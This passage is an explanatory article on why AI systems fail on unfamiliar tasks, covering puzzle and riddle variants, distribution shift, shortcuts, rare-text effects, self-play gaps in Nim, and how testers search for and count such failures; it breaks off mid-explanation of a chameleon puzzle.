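# Failures of AI Systems on Unfamiliar Tasks, and Whether Testers Will Keep Finding Them

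## What an out-of-distribution failure is, and three ways to ask whether failures are running out

An out-of-distribution failure is a mistake that an AI system makes on a task unlike those it learned from. Many such tasks are easy for people. Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*, created a set of these easy tasks by removing the difficulty from well-known puzzles. In one of the original puzzles, four people must cross a river in a boat that carries 100 kg. With their supplies they weigh 290 kg, so they have to shuttle back and forth. The edited version changes only the boat's capacity, to 300 kg, so everyone can cross together and the correct answer is one crossing. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model Anthropic released in 2024, added up the weights correctly and wrote that 290 kg was within the limit, but then ruled out a joint crossing "because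 the boat can only carry 300kg" and answered that five crossings were needed.

That model is long out of date, and newer ones handle altered river puzzles better, though not perfectly. On a harder one in *GIM*, a set of test problems from May 2026, four leading models averaged 0.796 out of 1. AI systems have also gone far beyond puzzles. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) mentions a gold-medal performance at the world finals of the ICPC, a university programming contest. It also mentions computer-checked progress on the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, and a reported formalisation, in the proof-checking language Lean, of the generalised Riemann hypothesis, a famous statement in number theory. The paper, from November 2026, is about elementary questions that such models still sometimes get wrong.

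Whether these failures are running out depends on what one counts, and the counting is easier to understand once the causes of the failures are clear.

### Learning from examples

Nearly all these systems are neural networks, which are large arrays of adjustable numbers. Their makers supply examples rather than rules, and adjust the numbers a little at a time until the output matches the examples well. Bhatia (2026), in *How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI’s Abilities*, shows the whole process on a small scale. He used the 15 puzzle, a four-by-four grid with fifteen numbered tiles and one gap, in which the player slides the tiles into order. A conventional program solved a million randomly scrambled boards, and each solved puzzle was written as a string with 16 symbols for the starting board, one symbol for each tile moved, and a full stop at the end. Bhatia trained a small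 model on these strings alone. It learned to predict the next symbol, which here amounts to choosing the next move.

On 3,000 new random boards, the model solved all but two. In 2,996 cases it played exactly the moves the conventional program would have played. Memorised answers can't explain that, since the puzzle has more than ten trillion arrangements. Then Bhatia gave the model a board one move from solved. It made a few moves and then tried to slide a tile that couldn't move. It also failed on a board that was already in order, where it only had to print the full stop. The model gave its first wrong moves a probability of over 97%.

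This happens because the million training examples were randomly scrambled boards, which are almost never close to solved. The chance that such a board is within 20 moves of the goal is about one in three million, so the training set probably contained none. The *training distribution* is the range and relative frequency of the examples a system learned from, and a task is *out-of-distribution* if it is very rare or absent in that distribution. Nearly solved boards are therefore out-of-distribution for Bhatia's model, even though they are the easiest ones for a person.

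*Distribution shift* is a broader term that covers any difference between the examples a system learned from and those it gets in use or in a test. Suppose someone put Bhatia's model into a phone game to give hints to players stuck near the end. The model solves 99.9% of random boards, but it would look useless in the game because most of the boards there would come from the region that its training left out.

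An *outlier task* is a task that a tester chooses or builds to be out-of-distribution for the system under test. The 300 kg boat puzzle is an example. The web has plenty of river puzzles with boats that are too small, and presumably very few in which the boat is big enough. A tester can't check this by counting examples, as Bhatia can, because companies mostly keep their training data private. Malek and colleagues tested the effect indirectly by retelling 64 of their easy puzzles in new settings, with the logic unchanged. Every model did better on the retold puzzles, so resemblance to the famous originals caused at least some of the errors.

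### The systems under test

Most of the systems in these tests are language models, which learn from large amounts of text to predict the next word or piece of a word and are then trained further to answer questions and follow instructions. A reasoning model is a language model that has also learned to work through many intermediate steps before it answers. Malek and colleagues found that reasoning models did better than the others on the edited puzzles but still made the same kinds of mistake. In the November 2026 tests by Kelly and colleagues, extra reasoning helped much less with images than with text and symbols.

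Some game-playing programs generate their own training examples through self-play. AlphaZero, which DeepMind built for chess, shogi and Go, learned by playing millions of games against itself. Its training distribution is therefore the set of positions reached in those games, and an opponent who plays strangely can lead such a program into positions that were rare in its training.

When a task takes many steps, as a computer game does, a language model usually works inside a *harness*, which is software that feeds it observations, keeps its notes and carries out its actions. A poor result may then be caused by the harness, so Kelly and colleagues used only questions that take a single reply.

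### How testers pick their tasks

*Adversarial selection* means choosing tasks because a system fails them, or because the tester expects it to. The Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI used it on a large scale for Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-level questions. According to Live Science's *Acing this new AI exam* (2026), contributors tried more than 70,000 questions on the models available at the time. The models failed about 13,000, and expert review cut those down to the final set. At the launch in January 2025 the best model scored 8.3%. That score overstates how often models failed on hard questions, because the builders had discarded the questions the models could answer, roughly four-fifths of those tried. By February 2026 the top score had reached 48.4%.

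The builders of elementary test sets work in much the same way. Malek and colleagues told their puzzle editors to check that large models still got the edited version wrong, and to edit it again if they didn't. Kelly and colleagues started from seed questions that five models had each tried four times in May and June 2026, with at least one wrong answer per question. This is a sensible and efficient way to find failures, but a model that gets 3% of such a set wrong probably gets less than 3% of everyday questions wrong, and the score alone doesn't show how much less.

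### How often the system fails

The *failure rate* is the share of tasks that a system fails when a tester draws the tasks at random from a stated population. The rate can't be interpreted without knowing the population. Bhatia's model fails on about 0.07% of randomly scrambled boards, based on two failures in 3,000, but on a far higher share of nearly solved boards.

Even a single question can have a failure rate, because a language model usually picks its words partly at random and may answer differently the next time. Wunderlich (2026), in *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, asked 53 models whether someone who wants to wash a car should walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. The right answer is to drive, since the car must be there. Mynavi News (2026), in *「50ｍ先の洗車場、歩くべきか、運転すべきか」*, reported that 11 models got it right on the first try, but only five did so in all ten tries of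 a repeat test. GPT-5, a model from OpenAI, was right 30% of the time. A screenshot of one answer, right or wrong, therefore can't show how often a model fails. The test also included a *human baseline*, the measured performance of people on the same task. Most readers would call the question trivial, but only 71.5% of 10,000 people chose to drive.

By November 2026, the five best models in Kelly and colleagues' test answered 96% to 98% of elementary questions correctly on a single try. The test has 544 questions, so each of these models would still get roughly 11 to 22 wrong in one pass. The questions come in families of four closely related versions. When the same five models had to be consistently right across repeated tries and across the versions in a family, their scores fell to between 80.5% and 92.4%.

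### Whether any failure exists

One counterexample is enough to show that failures exist, and if a great many people test a system, they will almost certainly find one. Let *p* be the failure rate, and let a tester make *n* independent tries. The system passes each try with probability 1 − *p* and all of them with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so the tester sees at least one failure with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

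| Failure rate *p* | Failures expected in 1,000 tries | Chance of at least one in 1,000 tries | Chance of at least one in 100,000 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10 | over 99.99% | practically 100% |
| 0.1% | 1 | about 63% | practically 100% |
| 0.01% | 0.1 | about 10% | over 99.99% |

Suppose a system's failure rate falls a hundredfold, from 1% to 0.01%. A lone tester with a thousand tries was almost certain to find a failure before the improvement, and now has about a one in ten chance. A hundred such testers are still almost certain to find at least one between them. They will find about ten, as many as the lone tester would have found before. Anyone who judges the system by the failures in circulation could easily conclude that it hasn't improved.

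The formula assumes that the tries are independent and that they come from the population *p* describes. Real testing breaks both assumptions, in opposite directions. A thousand rewordings of one question tend to pass or fail together, so testing them reveals much less than testing a thousand separate questions. But a tester who knows which inputs were rare in training can choose ones with a much higher *p* than an ordinary user faces. Someone testing Bhatia's model on random boards would need about 1,500 boards per failure, on average, and would almost never come across the solved board. Bhatia tried the easy boards first and found a failure immediately. A new example of an absurd answer is therefore weak evidence about how often the system fails in ordinary use.

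### How many new kinds of failure a tester finds

Another drawback of counting wrong answers is that many of them may be the same mistake. A *failure class* is a group of failed tasks with one common cause, counted as one failure. *Yield* is the number of new failure classes a tester finds per unit of testing effort, such as an hour, a thousand tries or a sum of money.

Grouping failures by cause can make the count much smaller. Malek and colleagues found that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, got 78 of 97 edited puzzles wrong. In 63 of those 78 answers, the people who checked them found assumptions or reasoning carried over from the original puzzle. Those 63 count as one class of failure, plus whatever caused the other 15. The errors of recent models also cluster. Kelly and colleagues attributed 73% of the wrong answers in their test to visual perception, though this is a subject area and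 could include several causes.

Yield and failure rate can move in opposite directions. If a system fails constantly for a single reason, testers will quickly find that one class of failure and nothing new after that. A patient tester could keep finding new classes for years in a system with hundreds of unrelated rare defects, even though its failure rate might be tiny. Yield also depends on the tester, because a better search method raises it even when the system hasn't changed. Comparing the yield from two systems therefore only works if the testers put in similar effort with similar tools.

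That effort often goes unrecorded. Google's *We’re launching Humanity’s First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* reports that leading models made significant progress on its elementary questions over six months, and invites the public to submit, by 15 December 2026, everyday questions that models still get wrong. The entries can show that failures exist, but to calculate a yield, we would also need to know how many questions the entrants tried and discarded, and how many of the failures they found share a cause.

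### Two positions

One position is that such failures result from learning from examples and will continue as long as AI systems learn that way. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus says in *This one important fact about current AI explains almost everything* that the problem is inherent in how neural networks learn.

The other position is that each generation of AI systems removes most of the previous generation's failures, until few remain. R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI* reported that Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, expects AI to remain better at some tasks than others but to become able to do almost any intellectual task that people do on a computer.

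Marcus is talking about tasks far from the training data, and Brockman about ordinary work at a computer. If ordinary work is seldom far from the training data, both could be right about the failure rate. Evidence could more easily settle a disagreement about yield. If the failures are inherent to the method, a tester who uses tasks outside the training distribution should keep finding new classes of failure in each new system with about the same effort. If each generation of systems removes them, each new class should take more effort to find than the last.

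## Why learned systems fail on unfamiliar inputs, and where a tester should look

Researchers have traced failures on unfamiliar inputs to at least five causes. A single wrong answer can have more than one cause, but each cause suggests a different kind of task for a tester to try.

### The examples fit more than one rule

Someone who sees the pairs 2→2, 4→4, 6→6 and 8→8 will probably guess that 7 goes with 7. But a rule that copies even numbers and subtracts one from odd numbers fits the four pairs just as well, and it pairs 7 with 6. Marcus (1998) built an experiment on this ambiguity in *Rethinking Eliminative Connectionism*.

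He trained small neural networks to copy ten-digit binary numbers. A network trained on all 1,024 of them learned the task easily. Then he trained a network on only the even numbers, which end in 0 in binary. When he gave it ten ones, it produced nine ones and a zero. Adding units or layers and changing the learning rate made no difference. Adults he informally tested on a five-digit version copied the final 1.

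The failure follows from how such networks learn. After each example, the training procedure changes the weight of the connection from unit *i* to output unit *j* by

Δw = η · δⱼ · aᵢ

Here η is the learning rate, aᵢ is the activity of unit *i*, and δⱼ depends only on the error of output *j*. The last input unit has an activity of 0 for every even number, so its weights never change from their random starting values. The last output unit learns to output 0, which is correct in every training example, and nothing the other nine output units learn about copying carries over to it. Seeing the missing digit in an earlier task didn't help either. Marcus taught one network to copy both even and odd numbers, then taught it to reverse strings using only even numbers, and it still couldn't reverse the odd ones.

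Small changes to a network's design are enough to produce the other result. Mitchell, Minervini and colleagues (2018), in *Extrapolation in NLP*, repeated the task with five digits. A plain network had a mean squared error of 0.99 on the odd numbers, while four modified networks had errors below 0.0001. One of the four applied the same function at every digit position. Another swapped the codes for 0 and 1, which they admit is "a cheap hack". The even numbers were consistent with more than one rule, and which rule the network learned depended on its design.

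More examples can also settle which rule a system learns. In *How Finite Brains Generalize Without Bound* (November 2026), small machines trained on binary addition with sums of up to 10 symbols got sums of those lengths right, but scored only 72% to 83% on inputs of 41 to 500 symbols. Training on up to 20 symbols nearly removed the errors, even for numbers of a hundred bits. On a modular arithmetic task, every run trained on up to 10 symbols failed on longer inputs, while every run trained on up to 20 succeeded. This kind of failure can therefore disappear quite suddenly once the examples exclude the wrong rule.

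Larger systems have the same problem, but it is harder to see. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training process underspecified if it can produce many different models that do equally well on ordinary test data. In one of its examples, an epidemic forecast, infections initially grow at a rate of β − 1/D, where β is the transmission rate and D is the number of days a person stays infectious. The early data determine only that difference. A transmission rate of 0.3 with 10 infectious days gives growth of 0.2 a day, and so does a rate of 0.7 with 2 days. But in the standard model, the first epidemic peaks with about 30% of the population infected at once, and the second with less than 5%.

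D'Amour and colleagues then trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The copies differed only in their random seed. On ordinary test photographs, their average accuracy was 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions, the average fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. A copy's accuracy on ordinary photographs barely predicted its accuracy on pixelated ones.

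A tester can therefore start by varying something that probably never varied in training, such as a digit, the length of the input, the make of camera or the range of the numbers. The networks in *Neural Arithmetic Logic Units* (2018), for example, learned to reproduce numbers between −5 and 5, and their errors grew steeply outside that range. It also helps to run each task on several versions of a system, since versions with the same score can fail on different inputs.

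### Shortcuts

A shortcut is a feature that predicts the right answer in the training examples but not elsewhere. D'Amour and colleagues cite a skin-lesion classifier that relied on surgical ink, because doctors had drawn marks around the lesions they thought were cancerous. The ink helped predict cancer in those pictures, so neither retraining with a new random seed nor adding more pictures of the same kind would remove the problem. But a classifier meant to help with diagnosis will get pictures that nobody has marked yet.

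Shortcuts in language can be harder to spot. If sentence A contradicts sentence B, then B contradicts A. Mitchell and colleagues checked whether a language system of the time had learned this. It recognised 85.9% of the contradictions in a standard test, but only 78.1% when they swapped the two sentences in each pair. They also built a version that had to treat both orders alike when detecting contradictions, and it scored 85.7% on the original order and 85.2% on the swapped one. Some of the original system's success must have depended on which sentence came first.

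Ordinary tests don't show how heavily a model relies on a shortcut. D'Amour and colleagues trained 100 versions of BERT, an early language model, to rate how similar two sentences are. All 100 versions agreed closely with human ratings, with correlations of 0.87 to 0.90. The researchers then checked whether each version rated "a doctor is walking" as more similar to "a man is walking" or to "a woman is walking", and repeated this for other professions. The correlation between these gender associations and the real share of women in each profession ranged from 0.3 to 0.7 across versions.

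Today's models learn from far more varied text, but the wording of a famous puzzle can still work as a shortcut, as in the boat puzzle where everyone fits in the boat. To find a shortcut, a tester needs a feature that usually goes with a certain answer and two sets of tasks. The first set keeps the feature but changes the correct answer, and the second removes the feature but keeps the answer. A system that does badly on both probably depends on the feature. If it does badly only on the first, it may also have learned the proper method but not use it when the feature is present.

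### The pull of familiar text

Language models first learn to predict text, and common text is easier to predict than rare text. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) reasoned that models would therefore do worse when the correct answer is rare text, even on tasks where that shouldn't matter. When GPT-4 decoded a cipher that shifts every letter by a fixed number of places, it was correct 51% of the time if the hidden message was a likely sentence and 13% if it was an unlikely string of words. When it reversed the order of words in a list, it was correct 97% of the time if the result was a likely sentence and 53% if it wasn't.

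For example, suppose a model has decoded part of a message, and the letters alone favor the correct reading over a wrong one by 60 to 40. If the wrong reading is ten times as common in ordinary text and the model takes that into account, the odds become 60 to 400, and it will pick the wrong reading about 87% of the time. GPT-4's mistakes often looked like this. It turned a sentence about something not planned from the beginning into "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet."

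Rare tasks, like rare answers, led to more errors. In a cipher that shifts each letter through the alphabet, GPT-4 did much better with a shift of 13 than with a shift of 12, which is over 100 times less common on the web. It could multiply by 9/5 and add 32, which converts Celsius to Fahrenheit, but it gave the wrong answer in an example that used 7/5 and 31 instead.

*When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) repeated part of the work on o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model. The gap between common and rare tasks had mostly disappeared. For instance, o1-preview formed acronyms from the first letters of words with 100% accuracy and from the second letters with 99.9%. But its accuracy on the cipher still ranged from 47% for the least likely messages to 92% for the most likely. The gap between tasks also returned on harder versions. The model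 sorted words into reverse alphabetical order about as well as into normal order, but when all the words began with the same letter, it did clearly worse on the reverse order.

That model is more than two years old, and today's best models get nearly all of Kelly and colleagues' elementary questions right, so easy tasks now leave little room for a gap between the common and rare versions. To see one, a tester has to start with a task that the system sometimes fails in its common form, then make a rare version that is no harder for a person. The tester can also usefully record the amount of reasoning, because o1-preview used far more on the rare acronym task with practically the same accuracy.

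Unusual input can also hurt performance, though McCoy and colleagues found that it matters less than unusual output. In *At the Edge of Understanding*, Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026) put typing errors into 5% of the words in MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. The score of GPT-5-thinking-nano, a small reasoning model, fell from 91.3% to 86.5%, which is a surprisingly large drop. Oddly, GPT-4o mini, an older model, lost about 7 points when 5% of the words had errors, but only 6 more when 75% did. Something other than the typing errors may have contributed, such as a difference in how the clean and altered questions were run.

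### Positions that self-play leaves out, and rules that need the whole board

As a self-play program improves, it gets less and less practice in positions that good players avoid. Zhou and Riis (2022), in *Impartial Games*, describe how a program can therefore become a "champion" without becoming an "expert". A champion wins from the standard starting position, if necessary by steering the game towards positions it knows, while an expert finds the best move in any legal position.

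They tested this with Nim, in which two players take turns removing any number of counters from one of several heaps, and whoever takes the last counter wins. The game has a complete solution, which involves writing the heap sizes in binary, lining up the columns and counting the ones in each. If every count is even, the player to move will lose against correct play. Otherwise, a winning move is one that makes every count even. With heaps of 1, 3, 5, 5 and 9, for example, the only winning move is to reduce the 9 to 2.

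Zhou and Riis built an AlphaZero-style program for the game of Nim that learned the right opening move but not the rule for finding it. One part of its network suggests moves, another estimates who is winning, and a search uses both to look ahead. From the standard start, with heaps of 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9, the network gave the correct move a probability of 97.9%. With heaps of 1, 3, 5, 5 and 9, it gave 97.4% to a losing move, and the search didn't find the winning move in more than four million simulations.

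The network did worse on larger boards. With five heaps, it was eventually right about who was winning in 90% of positions. With six heaps it was right in just over 60%, and with seven in about half, which is no better than guessing. Zhou and Riis attribute this to parity, which is whether a count is odd or even. Changing a single counter can change who is winning, so a player who sees all but a small part of the board may still know nothing about who is ahead, whereas in chess or Go, seeing most of the board usually gives a fair idea.

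Two control experiments support that explanation. When Zhou and Riis replaced the network with a lookup table on the five-heap board, the program picked the best move about twice as accurately. In the second, they let each player take counters only from certain heaps, which removes the need for parity, and the program learned the best strategy within ten rounds of training. But the best strategy in that version is to take one counter at a time, so it is easier in other ways too. The networks were also small, and Zhou and Riis don't claim to have proved that AlphaZero's method can't master Nim.

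Good test positions for a self-play program are legal ones that strong players would never reach, especially if the best move depends on an exact count over the whole board. Searches for positions that defeat Go programs start from the same idea. Language models need a different test, because the solution to Nim was published in 1901 and is probably in their training data. A tester would have to change the rules until the published solution no longer works.

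### The long tail

Some situations are individually rare but so numerous that one of them turns up fairly often. Vitaly Feldman's *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (2020) models data that contain many kinds of example, most of them rare. To get close to the best possible accuracy in this model, a learner has to memorise examples that appear only once, because it can't tell whether such an example is a mistake or the only sample of a real but rare kind.

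Memorising only helps with the kinds of cases that appeared in training. If a kind makes up one in *n* of all cases, the chance that *n* random examples miss it is (1 − 1/*n*)ⁿ, or about 37% for large *n*. The learner then has to rely on whichever examples the new case resembles. Marcus gives the example of a road accident involving an overturned double trailer. Phil Koopman, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, said that the car's system had not been trained on pictures of one, whereas a person would have seen that something big was in the road.

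ObjectNet tests image classifiers on photographs of familiar objects in varied settings and positions. D'Amour and colleagues found that their ResNet-50 copies averaged 75.9% accuracy on ImageNet but only 25.9% on ObjectNet. Many of the combinations of object, setting and position were probably rare, even though the objects were not. Just 100 objects in 50 places and 20 positions make 100,000 scenes. A tester can go through such a list and pick the scenes that people would understand at once but would seldom photograph or write about. New failures should be easy to find this way, but many may share a cause and so count as one class of failure.

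### A limit on how much a shift can cost

Shai Ben-David and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved an upper limit on the error that a system makes after a distribution shift. For a rule *h* that sorts inputs into two categories, the limit is

error on new data ≤ error on old data + ½*d* + λ

The distance *d* depends on which rules the system can learn. Any two of those rules disagree at some rate on the old data and at some rate on the new data. The largest difference between these two rates, over all pairs of rules, is ½*d*. The last term, λ, is the lowest sum of old-data error and new-data error that any single rule can reach. If a system has an error of 2% on the old data, ½*d* is 10% and λ is 1%, its error on the new data is at most 13%.

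This guarantee is useful when the distance is small, but the distance tends to be large for outlier tasks. In Marcus's experiment, the rules "copy the last digit" and "always answer 0" agree on every even number and disagree on every odd one, so ½*d* is 1 and the limit allows an error rate of 100%. λ is zero because copying is correct for all numbers, but both rules fit the training data equally well.

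A high limit means only that the theorem can't rule out failure. A network designed to treat all digits alike has fewer ways to be right about even numbers and wrong about odd ones, so its limit is lower. The limit applies to the average over the new data, so even when it is low, a tester who picks single cases can still find bad ones. In practice λ is also hard to measure, because that requires correct answers for the new data.

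### What happened when researchers rebuilt a test

Even an unintended shift can lower scores noticeably. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues made a new ImageNet test by following the original procedure as closely as they could. They took photos from the same website and a similar period, and gave labellers the same instructions. Accuracy was 11 to 14 percentage points lower on the new test, with the best model falling from 82.9% to 72.2%.

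The newest models lost slightly less accuracy than older ones, and the ranking hardly changed. If years of competition had tuned the models to the old test, the newest should have lost the most. The new accuracy was close to 1.11 times the old accuracy minus 20.2 points, so every 10 points gained on the old test brought about 11 on the new one. Recht and colleagues think the new images were just slightly harder. When they kept only the easiest candidate images, the models scored almost exactly as they had on the original test.

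John Miller and colleagues found the same pattern more widely in *Accuracy on the Line* (2021). Across many image models and several kinds of shift, accuracy after the shift usually rose in a nearly straight line with ordinary accuracy. The exceptions included some artificial corruptions and a set of tissue images from a different hospital. Where the pattern holds, developers who only try to improve the ordinary score will also reduce failures on the shifted data. The pattern is consistent with the spread among the 50 copies of ResNet-50, because those all had nearly the same ordinary score. A model with a higher ordinary score will probably do better after a shift, but a tester can't use that score to predict which of two models with equal scores will do better.

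Broader training data brought a larger improvement. D'Amour and colleagues compared ResNet-50 with BiT, a bigger classifier that had first learned from a collection of about 300 million images. These are their average scores:

| Test | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 75.9% | 86.2% |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% | 52.0% |
| Heavily pixelated ImageNet | 19.7% | 55.5% |

A gain of 10 points on the ordinary test came with gains of 26 and 36 points on the shifted ones. The comparison can't separate the effect of more data from that of a bigger model. Two equally good copies of BiT still disagreed on about 25% of the ObjectNet images, compared with 9% of ordinary images of the same kinds of object. Those classifiers are now outdated, but images were still the main weak point in Kelly and colleagues' November 2026 test.

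### Whether "out-of-distribution" still means anything

*The Next Decade in AI* (2020) describes neural networks as good at handling inputs that fall between their training examples and poor at handling inputs outside that range. This distinction is easy to apply to a network trained only on even numbers, but much harder to apply to a model trained on most of the public web, because almost anything a tester thinks of resembles something in the training data. Suresh and colleagues accept that true out-of-distribution data are hard to define for such models.

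In an older objection that goes further, reported by Mitchell and colleagues, the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich replied to Marcus that no method really extrapolates. On this view, a system seems to go beyond its examples because it represents the new case in a way that makes it resemble the old ones. Whether an input is outside the distribution would then depend on the system as well as the data. The even-number experiment illustrates this, because swapping the codes changed the result without adding any examples.

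Both objections are fair, but a tester can still measure how rare a task is, which is more useful than asking whether it is inside or outside the training distribution. Even when a model's training data includes both ciphers, a shift of 13 letters appears over 100 times as often as a shift of 12, and McCoy and colleagues could predict from such frequencies which tasks would be harder for GPT-4. Calling a task out-of-distribution only after the system fails it is circular and doesn't explain the failure. Estimating the rarity first, for example by counting similar tasks on the web, avoids this, although later training on private data can make the estimate wrong.

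Suresh and colleagues tried to measure how unfamiliar an input is to a model from the model's internal activity. They trained a small language model on simple stories without typing errors. They then trained a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to separate the model's activity into features. When every word in a story had a typing error, the number of active features rose by nearly 30%. Testers could use this method to detect that an input is unusual for a particular model before the model answers. But they would need access to its internal activity, which outside testers of commercial models rarely have.

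### People fail on unfamiliar tasks too

Many people got the car wash question wrong, so a wrong answer to an odd question doesn't prove that a system lacks general rules. McCoy and colleagues compare the flaws of language models to human flaws with a similar origin, such as a taste for fatty food, which was useful when such food was scarce and is harmful now that it is everywhere. Marcus's evidence about people is also weak. It comes from an informal test, and *Generalisation in Neural Networks Does not Require Feature Overlap* (2021) points out that people find his task easy because copying is an obvious rule to them. Other tasks, such as matching pictures of digits to categories, have no such obvious rule.

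The objection is strongest against the claim that such failures set AI apart from human intelligence. It is a weaker reason not to look for them, because people and AI systems often fail on different tasks. A person decoding a shift cipher with pen and paper has no more trouble with a shift of 12 than with a shift of 13. GPT-4 did worse with 12, and a tester who chose tasks only by how hard they are for people would probably have missed this.

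## Changing a known puzzle or game

The quickest way to make an outlier task is to start from a famous one. A *variant* is a task made from a known game or puzzle by changing its rules, wording, size or goal. Writing one can take a few minutes, and the original is still there for comparison, so a tester can check whether the change caused the failure. The usual changes are these:

| Change | What it tests |
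|---|---|
| New names or numbers, or an irrelevant clause | Whether the system does equally well on equivalent problems |
| Remove the difficulty | Whether it notices that the famous answer is now wrong |
| Change a rule | Whether it can follow a rule that contradicts the usual one |
| Edit the problem so that the usual method fails | Whether it checks that a method applies before using it |
| Apply a symmetry | Whether it gives matching answers to equivalent positions |
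| Enlarge the task | Whether its method still works with more parts |

### New names, new numbers or an extra clause

*Alice in Wonderland* (Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues, 2024) tested the models of the time on the question "Alice has *N* brothers and *M* sisters. How many sisters does Alice's brother have?" The answer is *M* + 1, because Alice is also his sister. The researchers wrote four versions with different small numbers and gave each one to the models at least 30 times.

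GPT-4 almost always solved the version with one sister and four brothers but almost never the version with four sisters and one brother, although the change in numbers doesn't make the problem harder. A tester who had tried only one of these versions would have concluded either that GPT-4 had mastered the problem or that it could not solve it. Averaged over all four versions and three styles of instruction, GPT-4o was right 65% of the time and Claude 3 Opus 43%, while most models stayed well below 20%.

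The study's control questions make it more useful than a collection of odd answers. Nezhurina and colleagues kept the same family and changed only the question, asking, for example, how many girls there are in total. The answer is also *M* + 1, and most models got it right nearly every time, whatever the numbers. So these models could add and could identify Alice as a girl. Oddly, adding the redundant sentence "Alice is female" to the original question raised the average scores, although the large differences between the four versions remained.

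In *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), Mirzadeh and colleagues similarly altered a well-known set of school maths problems by changing the numbers and adding irrelevant information. Malek and colleagues report that both changes lowered the scores of common models.

The early reasoning models o1-mini and DeepSeek-R1 still gave uneven results on versions of the Alice problem. The closest evidence for current models is Kelly and colleagues' November 2026 test, in which even the five best models scored lower when they had to be right on every try and every related version. Testers can therefore still find failures by swapping details, but they now have to try many questions, several times each.

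### Removing the difficulty

The puzzle with the 300 kg boat is one of 97 "unpuzzles". One would expect every model to do better on these than on the famous originals. Malek and colleagues found the opposite for all ten models they compared:

| Model | Original puzzles | Unpuzzles |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 79.4% | 17.5% |
| GPT-4o | 75.3% | 19.6% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 77.3% | 48.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 93.8% | 62.9% |
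| o3 | 87.6% | 74.2% |

The gap shrank from 62 points for Gemini 1.5 Pro to 13 for o3, a reasoning model from April 2025. That was fast progress for about a year, but it didn't continue as smoothly as the table might suggest. In *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) tried the same change on nine models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They took 30 riddles from the internet and removed the trick from each. In one original, a horse on a 5-metre rope reaches food 15 metres away, and the trick is that the other end of the rope isn't tied to anything. In the edited version, the rope is tied to a post, but the food is only 3 metres away, so the horse can reach it.

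The models solved 84.9% of the real riddles and 50.7% of the edited ones. A hundred people, who each answered three of each kind, did better on the edited riddles, solving 80.5% of them and 50.5% of the real ones. When the models got an edited riddle wrong, they were looking for a trick in 90.8% of cases. Gemini 3.1 Pro did much better than the other models, solving 91% of the riddles across both kinds.

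One objection is that expecting a trick is sensible, because questions that look like riddles nearly always have one. Fascendini and colleagues reply that their conclusion holds because the models still failed to check whether the question needed a trick. The human results support them, because people also know what riddles are like and mostly noticed when the trick was gone.

A bigger limitation is that none of the nine models had its reasoning mode switched on, so the scores only measure how well they answer straight away. The o3 result suggests that time to think would have closed much of the gap, but probably not all of it, since leading models still lost points on the altered river puzzle in *GIM* in May 2026.

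### Changing a rule

In base 9, the digits run from 0 to 8 and each column is worth nine times the one to its right. So 57 + 28 is 86, because 7 + 8 is one nine and six units. Anyone who answers 85 has added in base ten. Sums like this make good tests because testers can tell from the wrong answer which habit produced it. In *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023), Wu and colleagues tested that year's models on arithmetic in base 9 and chess with the knights and bishops swapped, and the models did worse than on the ordinary versions.

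*Spec2Game* (Cai, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested changed rules by having models write the games. The researchers wrote detailed specifications for 15 small games, including Snake and Tetris, and nine altered versions of each specification. Six models each turned all 150 specifications into programs three times, and an automatic marking scheme scored the programs out of 100.

If the models had relied on knowing the standard specifications, they should have scored lower on the altered games. Of the 90 comparisons, one for each model and game, the average score was lower on the altered version in 47 and higher in 43. Overall, Grok 4.3, Qwen3.8 Max and GLM-5.2 did worse on the altered games, while DeepSeek V4 Pro, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K2.6 did better.

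This is roughly what would happen if the changes made no difference. But it was a weak test of whether models can handle unfamiliar rules, because the standard specifications were already unfamiliar. In the standard specification for Snake, a snake that leaves through the top or bottom comes back on the opposite side, but one that touches the left or right wall dies. Cai and colleagues chose such rules so that models couldn't just reproduce the usual game. Many of the changes, such as giving the player seven health points instead of five, were also too small to conflict with any learned pattern.

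The scores on the standard specifications are more informative. Across 14 models, the programs averaged 81 out of 100 for having the right objects, but only 46 for following the rules and 44 for goals and endings. Reasoning was turned off here too, and the models couldn't run their programs to look for mistakes, so a programmer using the same models would probably get better results. To find out how many of the errors come from unfamiliar rules, a tester would need to also test the ordinary version of each game and make changes that a player would notice at once.

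### Making the usual method fail

An island has 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons. When two chameleons of different colours meet, both change to the third colour. Can they all end up the same colour?

The usual solution is to compare the numbers of chameleons of each colour. Each meeting takes one away from two of the colours and adds two to the third, so the difference between any two colours either stays the same or changes by 3. For all the chameleons to match, the other two colours must both reach zero, so the difference between those two must have started as a multiple of 3. The differences here are 2, 2 and 4, none of which is a multiple of 3, so the answer is no.

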